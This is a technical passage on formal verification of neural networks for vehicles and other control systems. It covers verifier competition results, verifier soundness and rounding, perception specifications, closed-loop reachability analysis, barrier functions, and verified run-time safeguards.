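Verifiers can check some properties of networks with millions of parameters when few inputs vary, or when the developers have trained the network with verification in mind. The computation required is still a serious obstacle when thousands of inputs vary together and simple bounds are loose. On the traffic sign benchmark, for instance, no program proved any property, although α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45. The largest network in the competition is also small compared with a current language model.

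### Who checks the verifiers

All these results depend on programs that can contain errors. In 2026 the organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished program, accounts for 955 of them. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so in most of these cases Agate had probably found a real violation but failed to document it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The count does not separate bad counterexamples from false proofs, which are more dangerous because they may put an unsafe network into service.

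False proofs are also harder to detect. If two programs disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the program that reported a violation. But if a program reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the proof counts as correct. SobolBox received credit for 204 such proofs, even though it only samples the network and searches near its highest and lowest outputs. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers marked only two of SobolBox's answers wrong in the whole competition, so having no answers marked wrong is weak evidence that a program proves what it reports.

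The transformer benchmark has the same weakness. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. A program that reported a proof for every case without checking any of them would also have scored 200, so we can't tell from the score whether ACT's method is better.

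SoundnessBench is an attempt to fix this. Its designers hid counterexamples in some of the networks, where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. In 2026, NeuralSAT lost points on eight of the 60 cases. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found 45 violations, more than any other program. Its only penalty in the competition was on a SoundnessBench case that no other program answered. Nobody had a counterexample that could refute a proof, so the penalty was most likely for an invalid counterexample.

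### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a bug-free verifier may prove a property of a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verification methods treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network. A property that holds by only a tiny margin in the proof may fail on the device.

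Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say this about graphics processors. In 2026 they entered it in a competition on a machine with a graphics processor.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the property's conditions by a small margin. A true property could therefore be judged false, and a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001,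 the program that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the other programs' proofs stand.

Contradictory answers can therefore both still earn points in those borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded numbers, so holding the software fixed makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't settle whether the property holds for the mathematical network. It is safer for an engineer to prove the property with a margin large enough to cover the rounding error.

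A proof that a second, much simpler program can check would be better evidence than a clean record. KeYmaera X already checks the proofs that GPT-5 writes. Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the coding assistant Claude Code write over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the regular cases, and the organisers found no wrong answers among them, but there is no proof that the program itself is correct. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually. One obstacle is length, because a proof that no counterexample exists may have to include every case that the verifier split off, while a counterexample is a single input.

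## Perception, where the property to prove is missing

The freeway theorem guarantees that a car obeys the limit v_sl, a number the car already has. If the camera reads a 50 sign as 80, the theorem still holds, and the car keeps to 80. To rule out that error, engineers would have to define what it means to read a sign correctly when the input is only pixels, and then prove that the camera's network does so.

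The second premise of the case against verification is that for many tasks nobody can write such a definition. "The speed is at most 20 beyond this point" is easy to write as a formula. But nobody has turned "the network recognises every pedestrian" into a formula over pixel values, because pedestrians can wear anything, stand in any light and be half hidden behind a parked van.

If someone found that formula, a computer could evaluate it on every image instead of running the network, unless the formula was too slow or needed too much memory, as the ACAS Xu table did. A rough version for pedestrians is that an image shows one if some combination of person, posture, lighting and camera position would produce it. Completing this formula would require a mathematical description of how scenes turn into images.

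"The reported distance equals the true distance" is a precise property, but it refers to the world outside the car. Proving it requires a description of how that world produces pixels. That description is the main thing missing, and the network's weights contain no information about it.

### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Seshia and colleagues suspect that a specification may be impossible if the task involves some version of the Turing test, where human judgement is the standard. They advise that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem!" Besides their minimum-distance requirement for the whole vehicle, they would accept a "likely specification" of the network, inferred from its behaviour and used for testing.

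The minimum distance is easy to write down because its definition doesn't involve the network. But proving that the system maintains it requires a statement relating what is in front of the camera to what the controller receives, such as "if an object is 50 metres ahead, the controller receives a distance between 46 and 54". That statement is a rough specification of the perception network.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three assumptions that existing proofs about vehicles make and that fail for real autonomous systems:

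1. The system knows the positions and speeds that matter for safety, at least to within a stated error.
2. The designers know which actions the vehicle and everyone around it might take in each state.
3. The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict what those actions do.

A wet road can violate the third assumption whether a network or a hand-written program controls the brakes, and an unpredictable driver can violate the second. Only the first assumption depends on perception. It is hardest to satisfy with end-to-end learning, where a single network turns images directly into steering and braking, because that network may never compute a position.

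Fulton and colleagues use the example of a car that has to stop at a sign. Their proof limits the car's acceleration by the freeway model's safe distance, with a target speed of zero. It treats the sign's position as known, but a real car has to find the sign in its camera images.

Their own system, FOSSIL, finds objects by comparing parts of the image with stored templates and blocks any action that would be unsafe given those positions. They tried it on the Atari game *Road Runner*, where the player has to avoid a car and a coyote. The game draws its objects from a few fixed patterns of pixels, so a template is close to the missing formula. Pedestrians have no fixed appearance, and Fulton and colleagues leave open how to ensure that template matching, or any other vision system, is robust.

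They do suggest some partial specifications. Objects should not vanish from one frame to the next or move in physically impossible ways, and certain changes in rotation or lighting should not affect the output. These properties are worth checking, but a network that never reports anyone satisfies all of them. Existing tools are also awkward to use for these checks. Provers for vehicles can model change over time, but usually only in systems with 10 to 15 differential equations. Verifiers for image networks can handle thousands of inputs, but they don't model how one frame follows another.

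### Robust and wrong

Local robustness avoids the question of what a sign looks like, because it only compares the network's answers with one another.

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara proposed the traffic sign benchmark in VNN-COMP. They trained three networks on German road signs in 43 classes. Nearly all the weights in these networks are either −1 or 1, which makes them suitable for computers with little memory and power. For each network, they picked three test images and five limits on how much every colour value may change (1, 3, 5, 10 or 15), giving 45 cases in total.

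α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, and only nine cases remained open. Since 18 cases have a limit of 1 or 3, at least nine of the violations must involve changes of 3 or less, which a person would hardly notice. The property is mostly false for these networks, so faster verifiers would not help.

Even if a proof of robustness had succeeded, it would not have shown that the network reads signs correctly. The least accurate of the three networks misclassifies 18% of the German test images, and a proof of robustness around one of those images would show that the network also misreads slightly altered versions of it. A network that labels every image "stop" is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove this immediately.

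We could require the correct answer instead of the same answer. Someone then has to label each image by hand, and the specification covers only images very close to the labelled ones. A new photograph of the same sign in the shade, or from another angle, differs by far more than 15 in many of its pixels. A limit on pixel changes also can't describe how one country's signs differ from another's. Eraşcu and Postovan also tested their networks on foreign signs, using only the classes that the countries share. The network that got 96% of the German signs right got 88% of the Belgian and 82% of the Chinese ones.

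A larger limit can make the property impossible to satisfy. Suppose two dark photographs are identical except that one shows a 50 and the other an 80, with digits at a brightness of 100 on a background of 130. A blank sign with a brightness of 115 is within 15 of both. A network that is right and robust on both photographs would have to classify the same blank sign as both "50" and "80".

The table lists α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. The last three use image generators.

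| Benchmark | Property | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Same sign after small changes to every colour value | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Object detection | At least one box still predicts the same object after small changes | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Slanted digits | Correct digit for every distortion from a generator | 72 | 64 | 8 |
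| Car distance | Estimate close to the distance given to the generator | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Steering close to that of a linear model | 60 | 59 | 1 |

The object detection benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. Of its 72 cases, 66 have been proved, which shows that verifiers can handle tasks beyond choosing one label for a whole picture. But the property only requires the network to keep a detection it has already made when the image is altered, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian the network missed in the original photograph.

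The indoor benchmark replaces arbitrary pixel changes with those that a moving camera would cause. Its designers use a dense three-dimensional map of the room to calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This is closer to what happens on a robot, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards, which a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in ten microseconds. A longer movement would widen the range of every pixel and make the property harder to prove.

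### Generated images in place of a camera

An image generator is a network trained to produce realistic images from a few numbers. If some of those numbers describe the scene, such as the distance to the car ahead, the generator can serve as the missing description of how scenes become images. A verifier can treat the generator and the perception network as a single network with the scene as its input. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to four or five numbers, and the property to prove can refer to real distances.

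In the car distance benchmark, by Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that when the requested distance lies within a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly larger one. α,β-CROWN proved this in eight of 21 cases, disproved it in 12 and left one undecided.

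Even a proof of this property would not guarantee correct distance estimates for real cars. The network that estimates the distance is the *discriminator*, which developers train alongside the generator to tell real images from generated ones. If the generator drew cars at 20 metres when asked for 30, and the discriminator had learned to estimate 30 metres for those images, the property would hold but the estimate would be wrong for a real car.

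The taxiing benchmark combines a generator with a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Two of the four inputs describe the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two vary the conditions. The property to prove is that the steering command stays within a stated margin of a simple linear model's command. Nine programs solved all 60 cases, proving the property in 59. A proof allows an engineer to analyse the linear model in place of the network, so long as the analysis includes the margin, but it does not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

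The most serious gap is between generated and real images. In the car benchmark, five numbers determine an image of up to 4,096 pixels, so the generator can produce only a small fraction of all possible images, and a real photograph will almost never match one exactly. If the training photographs contained no skid marks or puddles, the generator may be unable to draw them, in which case the proof doesn't cover images that show them. A verifier could extend the proof to all images within some distance of a generated one, but someone would still need data to support the claim that real photographs are that close.

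*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to apply this approach to whole runs instead of single images. The procedure divides the possible starting states into small cells, then simulates many runs from each cell to look for a failure. To prove there is none, it computes bounds on every image the stand-in for the camera can produce from the current states, then on the controller's actions, and then on the next states. It can therefore cover how each action changes the next image, which the VNN-COMP benchmarks leave out. The guarantee still applies to the stand-in, not the camera.

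### A bound on the error

We can also leave the images out of the proof. In the braking example, suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to the sign is never more than 4 metres too high. The controller then needs to brake at the first estimate of 57 metres or less. While it holds its speed, the last estimate was above 57 metres, so the true distance was above 53 metres, and the old proof applies.

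The assumption about the estimate is a simple *perception contract*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines such a contract by two conditions. First, the contract must allow every output the real perception system produces, at least under some environmental conditions, such as clear days. Second, the controller must keep the vehicle within a given set of safe states, whichever of the allowed outputs it receives. That set has the same role as the invariant in the freeway proof.

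This gives engineers the missing specification, which they can derive from what the car needs. The braking proof uses only the upper limit on the estimate. If the camera underestimates the distance, the car brakes early, which is a nuisance but does not break the speed limit. A contract can therefore be much weaker than a requirement that the network be accurate.

Engineers can prove the second condition with the methods used for the freeway and the trains. The first condition is again about real images. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof, so the researchers check this condition on recorded inputs and outputs. Earlier work had built contracts from data in this way for lane keeping and automated landing.

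The overall result is therefore statistical. If 10,000 independent test images contain no violation of the contract, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images violate it. At ten images per second, that still allows one violation every five and a half minutes. To lower that limit to one violation per 1,000 hours of driving, the engineers would need about 108 million images without a violation.

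Many violations would be harmless, since an error matters only when the car is about to run out of room to brake. But successive images are not independent. A branch that hides part of a sign can cause an error in every frame until the car has passed. The test images also have to represent the conditions in which the car will drive, including future ones, such as next winter's weather, that nobody can sample in advance.

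Fulton and colleagues object to purely statistical safety cases because such cases need unrealistic amounts of driving and must be started again after even a slight modification. A contract reduces the second problem. If engineers retrain the camera network, they have to repeat the measurements, but the proof about the controller remains valid as long as the new network meets the same contract.

Lane keeping and landing also suit contracts because they depend on the vehicle's own position and angle, which other instruments can measure during testing. A bound on the distance error is less useful for pedestrians, since a network that misses a pedestrian outputs no distance. The contract would have to require a detection whenever a pedestrian is present, and people would have to label which test images contain pedestrians.

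### Searching for a crash

The vehicle-level specification that Seshia and colleagues recommend is most useful for *falsification*, searching for a run that violates the property rather than trying to prove that none exists. In a simulator, the program has access to every object's position, so it can check the minimum distance directly.

Take an automatic emergency brake in a car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 90 metres to stop. A search can proceed in three steps:

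1. Simulate the car with a perfect detector. If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, the car hits it anyway, so the network cannot be at fault.
2. Simulate the car with a detector that never reports anything. If the car still passes safely, because the obstacle is in another lane, for instance, the network's answer makes no difference.
3. In the remaining scenes, look for images that the network gets wrong, and run the full simulation to see whether the error causes a crash.

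This search treats errors differently from a robustness check. If the obstacle comes into view at 120 metres and the camera delivers ten images per second, the network can miss it nine times in a row and the car still stops three metres short of it. In a test of single images, each of those misses would count against the network. For runs that end in a crash, Seshia and colleagues suggest using existing methods for explaining failures to find out whether the learned component was responsible.

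A crash in the simulator is useful because engineers can inspect it and retrain the network on similar scenes. A search that finds no crash proves nothing about the scenes it did not try, just as 201 successful test runs did not reveal the fault in the 52-metre braking rule. Simulated images may also differ from real ones, as images from generators may.

### Networks that do have specifications

None of this applies to the ACAS Xu networks, because their ten properties could refer directly to distances, angles and speeds.

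Several other networks in the 2026 competition are similar. One group predicts how to run an electricity grid. Its specification comes from physics, which requires the power at each node to balance, and from the equipment, which sets limits for lines, generators and voltages. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, which allow small violations, and refuted six. Another network estimates where an entry is stored in a database. The correct position is known, so the specification is a limit on the error.

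The second premise is therefore true of perception but not of neural networks in general. Even a hand-coded pedestrian detector would lack a complete specification, for the same reason.

Proofs about neural networks are rare partly because, in many cases, nobody has stated the property to prove. People often train a network because they cannot write down a rule for the task, so they use labelled examples instead. An engineer who could state exactly what a pedestrian looks like would have less reason to train a network.

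## Proving a neural controller safe over time

Verifiers now prove or disprove the ACAS Xu properties in seconds, but each check covers a single decision. The third premise of the case against verification is that a vehicle has to stay safe for an unlimited time, and checking its network does not prove that it will.

Engineers call a check of the network alone *open loop* and a check of the network together with the vehicle it steers *closed loop*. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that an open-loop property usually concerns the network's outputs, whereas a closed-loop property concerns the vehicle's states. A closed-loop proof must therefore include the vehicle's equations of motion as well as the network's weights.

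### Enclosing every state, step by step

The *reachable set* contains all the states a system can get into from a given set of starting states within a given time. If none of them is unsafe, the system is safe for that long. Nobody can compute this set exactly for most systems, so programs compute an enclosure, a larger set with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. For a neural controller, this *reachability analysis* works as follows:

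1. Enclose all permitted starting states, for instance in a box that gives a range for each variable.
2. Compute limits on the network's outputs for every state in the enclosure, using bound propagation or a similar method.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the vehicle can be in up to the next decision.
4. Feed the new enclosure to the network and repeat.

The proof succeeds if no enclosure contains an unsafe state. If one does, the result is "unknown", because the vehicle may never reach that state.

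An over-estimate in one step can grow in every later step. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and in each step the controller moves it by u = −x/2, halfway back to the centre. If x starts between −1 and 1, the car is within a millimetre of the centre after ten steps.

With plain intervals, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new position x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation includes cases where a car on the right of the lane steers further right, which the controller never does. The limits grow to ±2.25 metres after the second step and ±58 metres after the tenth.

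A verifier can solve this by tracking how u depends on x. The new position is then exactly x − x/2 = x/2. For a network, a verifier can usually find only an approximate relation, such as u being within 0.1 of −x/2. The limits on x then shrink from ±1 to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3, and eventually settle at ±0.2. The error stays small because the controller halves it in every step. If the controller removed only 1% of the deviation each time, the same error of 0.1 per step would build up until the limits approached ±10 metres.

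Boxes also fit badly when the motion rotates a set of states. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright square around it has sides 41% longer, and enclosing that square after a second such turn makes the sides twice their original length. Programs can use more flexible shapes, which take more computation, or divide the starting states into small pieces and follow each piece separately.

### Five seconds of cruise control

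*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four closed-loop verification programs, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. ARCH-COMP is an annual competition that does not rank its participants. CROWN-Reach builds on the bound propagation in α,β-CROWN.

In the cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. Every tenth of a second it receives the car's speed, the chosen cruising speed, the desired time gap, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, while the controlled car travels at 30 to 30.2. The lead car then slows at about 2 metres per second squared. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds. At the start,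 this required gap is about 52 metres.

CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and JuliaReach in 0.5. But the benchmark is easy to pass. Under its equations, even a controller that neither braked nor accelerated would pass. From the least favourable start, its car would still be about 67 metres behind the lead car after 5 seconds. It would get too close between six and seven seconds after the start and hit the lead car after a little over ten.

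The 2011 cruise control proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor holds for unlimited time, for anything the lead car's engine and brakes can do, and for every braking power and delay. Reachability analysis needs a new run for every change. Covering speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second for both cars, in intervals as narrow as the benchmark's, would take 40,000 runs, or about a day and a half with CORA. The result would still cover only 5 seconds and one manoeuvre by the lead car.

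The 2011 theorem applies only to controllers that follow its rules, and it does not show that a trained network follows them. CORA's proof is about a particular network, and nobody had to find an invariant for it, although the CORA team tuned the program's settings for each benchmark.

### Aircraft, spacecraft and quadrotors

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop benchmark based on ACAS X. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory selects the next one, advising the pilot whether to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet (about 40 metres) above an intruder, is already descending, and has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds.

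An advisory usually leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations. Following every possible choice is difficult for some of the programs, so they assume that the pilot always picks the middle value, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. A proof for the second kind of pilot does not strictly cover one who varies, since a different response can lead to a different advisory. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases:

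| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot picks the middle value | Pilot picks the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

No advisory could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. The strongest acceleration in the model is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot pulls up that hard from the first second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and is sinking at 25.5 feet per second loses 29.5 feet, which leaves 99.5 feet between them. The requirement also doesn't account for horizontal distance. During these ten seconds the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from passing each other, so a violation is not yet a near mid-air collision.

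In the spacecraft benchmark, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons steers a spacecraft towards a docking target for 40 seconds, under a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure of the possible states grew so much that it returned "unknown" after 95 seconds of computing. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft stays within the speed limit only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

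Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a curved function of position. The starting states probably contribute too. In the corner closest to the target, the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a tiny over-estimate is enough to make the proof fail.

The table gives the time each program needed for a proof on a selection of the benchmarks. A dash means there is no result.

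| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Car driving to a goal | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 128 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 128 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor holding its height | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
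| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 | Not proved | – | Not proved |

The two robot networks are the same size and perform the same task, but CORA was about 180 times faster on the one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Training with verification in mind therefore also helps in closed loops. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach produced a proof only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of six variables.

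Frequent decisions also make safety harder to prove. A controller that balances a pole on a moving cart makes 50 decisions a second, or 500 over the ten-second benchmark. Only CORA found a proof, and only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The programs proved and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

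Whether a controller is found safe can also depend on how the verification program models time. One benchmark requires a pendulum to swing into a given range within half a second and stay there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does when the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The immrax team assumed that the network updates its output continuously, and found a violation.

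Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, replaced the pendulum's continuous motion with discrete steps and also found that the requirement fails. Their program, CLIPPER, is meant to limit the over-estimate by treating all the steps as one calculation that contains a copy of the network for each decision. It starts with boxes and, where these are too loose, computes linear bounds across many steps at once, which preserve the connection between early and late states. It can also split the calculation in the middle of a run. In two tests, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

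In discrete time, CLIPPER proved the cruise control property in 0.5 seconds, while CORA took 60. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold in that setting, failing on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. This is clear progress on speed, but CLIPPER still needs a time limit.

### When nothing new can happen

Reachability analysis can sometimes prove safety for an unlimited time. In the lane example with the approximate relation, the car starts within ±1 and is within ±0.6 after one step. Every state it can reach in that step was already a permitted starting state, so no later step can take it outside ±1. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, which the program found automatically.

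*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cruise control behind a car that drives at constant speed. Its controllers are trained Boolean circuits that divide the possible states into cells and assign one acceleration to each cell. A program can look up the exact acceleration for a cell instead of estimating the network's output. Up to a chosen maximum gap, the starting states cover about 96% of those in which the cars are getting closer and braking can still prevent a collision.

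The circuits did not pass verification as trained. When an enclosure reaches a collision, the researchers' program, ReachECO, searches for safer actions, going back several steps before the collision if necessary, and changes the relevant cells. All five controllers passed after repair, with a guarantee that holds for unlimited time. Verification and repair together took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, and 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which a collision is inevitable.

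Kresse and colleagues also certified that three controllers for the docking task are safe until the spacecraft docks. These controllers were their own repaired circuits, so the network in the competition has still not been proved safe. The method depends on enclosures that stop growing, and the researchers say the most important remaining challenge is handling systems with more variables.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

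Another approach is to propose an invariant first and then check it. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state so that

- B is at most 0 in every starting state,
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state, and
- a step from a state where B is at most 0 always leads to another such state.

In continuous time, the last condition becomes that B must be decreasing wherever it equals 0. Together, these conditions mean that the system can never become unsafe. If the car in the lane example must stay within 1.5 metres of the centre, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier function.

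A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step. For the car that moves exactly halfway back each time, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. With the error of 0.1, V is certain to fall only while the car is more than 0.2 metres from the centre, so the proof shows that the car gets close to the centre but not that it reaches it. Unlike a barrier function, a Lyapunov function can rule out a controller that is safe only because it does nothing, since V would not decrease.

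These conditions concern single states or single steps, so a verifier can check them without following a whole run. A person can propose the function, or a second neural network can learn it. The verifier then uses branch and bound or a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic to search for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it can rule out every such state, the proof is complete.

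Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) write in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that such exact checks can be difficult to scale to many state variables and deeper networks. They instead use bound propagation, and train the controller together with a measure of distance in which any two runs of the system move closer together. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, this took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation time.

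Whether intervals can prove a condition can depend on how they write the formula. In one of their small examples, a quantity must not be positive. Intervals place it between −5.75 and 1.5 if the formula is in its usual form, but between −5 and 0 if the same formula delays a multiplication, so only the rearranged formula gives a proof. The result for the quadrotor applies only while the runs stay inside the region that the program checked. A guarantee for unlimited time would also need a proof that the runs never leave it.

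### Checking the network once

People have already found invariants for the proofs about cars and trains. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse these invariants for neural networks with a method called VerSAILLE. The method turns the control envelope from a dL proof into a property that a verifier can check on the network. If the verifier proves that the network always chooses an action from the envelope, the dL proof's safety guarantee also holds for the network, for unlimited time.

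Take the earlier car that has to slow to 20 metres per second by the time it reaches a sign. With v for its speed and d for the distance to the sign, the freeway model's safe distance gives this property:

`0 ≤ v ≤ 40 and 0 ≤ d < (v² − 20²)/10 + v/10 → the network brakes`

At 30 metres per second, the right side of the inequality is again 53 metres. The property does not involve time, because the dL proof already accounts for the motion, so the verifier has to check the network only once, for two inputs, and the result also covers every later decision.

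The term v² makes the boundary curved, and many verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed NCubeV, a verifier that also accepts polynomials. They proved that networks for vertical collision avoidance are safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and mapped the regions of counterexamples in others.

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with NCubeV on cruise control. For NCubeV, they trained ReLU networks, used the tool to find the states in which the networks broke the rules, retrained the networks on those states, and repeated this until the proof succeeded. This took 1,760 seconds on average (about half an hour), far longer than ReachECO needed for its circuits.

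The method can reject a network that is safe. A car that approaches from far away and always starts braking 150 metres before the sign will never be 52 metres away at 30 metres per second, even if it was travelling at 40 before it braked. The property still requires the network to brake in that state, but training may have taught it nothing about that state.

### Joining the two proofs

VerSAILLE produces two proofs, one in KeYmaera X about the vehicle and one in NCubeV about the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues object in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that people had to join the two by hand. If one proof uses speed in metres per second and the other uses the rescaled numbers that the network receives, both proofs can be correct and the conclusion drawn from them still wrong.

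Their solution is Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the property of the network once. Software translates the property into a task for a verifier and a statement for a general-purpose theorem prover, in which a person proves that every controller with this property is safe. They demonstrate this on a car in a crosswind, using four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra).

In each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position changes by its velocity plus the wind. A sensor reports the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading s₁ and the previous one, s₀, and outputs a change in velocity. The verifier has to prove this property:

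`|s₀| ≤ 3.25 and |s₁| ≤ 3.25 → |output − (s₀ − 2s₁)| < 1.25`

The network's output therefore differs from the simple rule s₀ − 2s₁ by less than 1.25. When we put this into the equations of motion, the old position, the velocity and the wind speed cancel out. The car's next distance from the centre of the road depends only on the latest change in the wind, the sensor errors (one of which counts twice) and the network's deviation from the rule. This distance is less than 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the property applies again, and the car stays within 3 units of the centre for as long as it drives.

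*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Every 12 hours it chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

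In the model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. If the doses are far enough apart, all earlier ones are already wearing off when the network chooses the next, so their combined contribution can only fall from then on. It is therefore enough that the present concentration c plus the peak from the new dose stays within the limit:

`c + k · dose ≤ limit`

Here k depends on the patient, and the condition is linear, so the verifier Marabou can check it. The researchers then proved in Rocq that the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient receives.

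Sirman and colleagues acknowledge their work's weak points. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The model of the body is simple, and many systems may have no linear property that is sufficient. They trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. A network that gave hardly any of the drug would also satisfy the property but leave the infection untreated.

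Checking a neural network alone does not show that a vehicle stays safe, but the check can be combined with a separate proof that every controller with a certain property is safe for all time. The remaining obstacle is finding that property. Cruise control, the climb of an aircraft, a car in a crosswind and the level of a drug each involve a few physical quantities that people understand well enough to write down an invariant. The quadrotor in ARCH-COMP has 12 state variables and a network of only 192 neurons, and the best guarantee for it lasts five seconds.

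## Verified safeguards around an unverified network

The three premises are about proving properties of a network, so they are an obstacle to building a safe vehicle only if the network itself must be verified. Engineers can avoid verifying it by putting a small verified program between the network and the brakes.

### Who decides at 25 metres

In this design, the network proposes an action. A *run-time monitor*, a small program that runs while the car drives, checks whether the action lies in a proved control envelope. If it does, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car uses a proved fallback, usually full braking.

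The freeway model already supplies both the envelope and the fallback. The car in the camera example travels at 60 km/h towards a zone with a limit of 50. It accelerates at up to 4 metres per second squared, brakes gently at 2 and reacts within a tenth of a second. The network may choose freely as long as the zone is at least 26.3 metres away. The braking alone, from 60 to 50 km/h, takes 21.2 metres.

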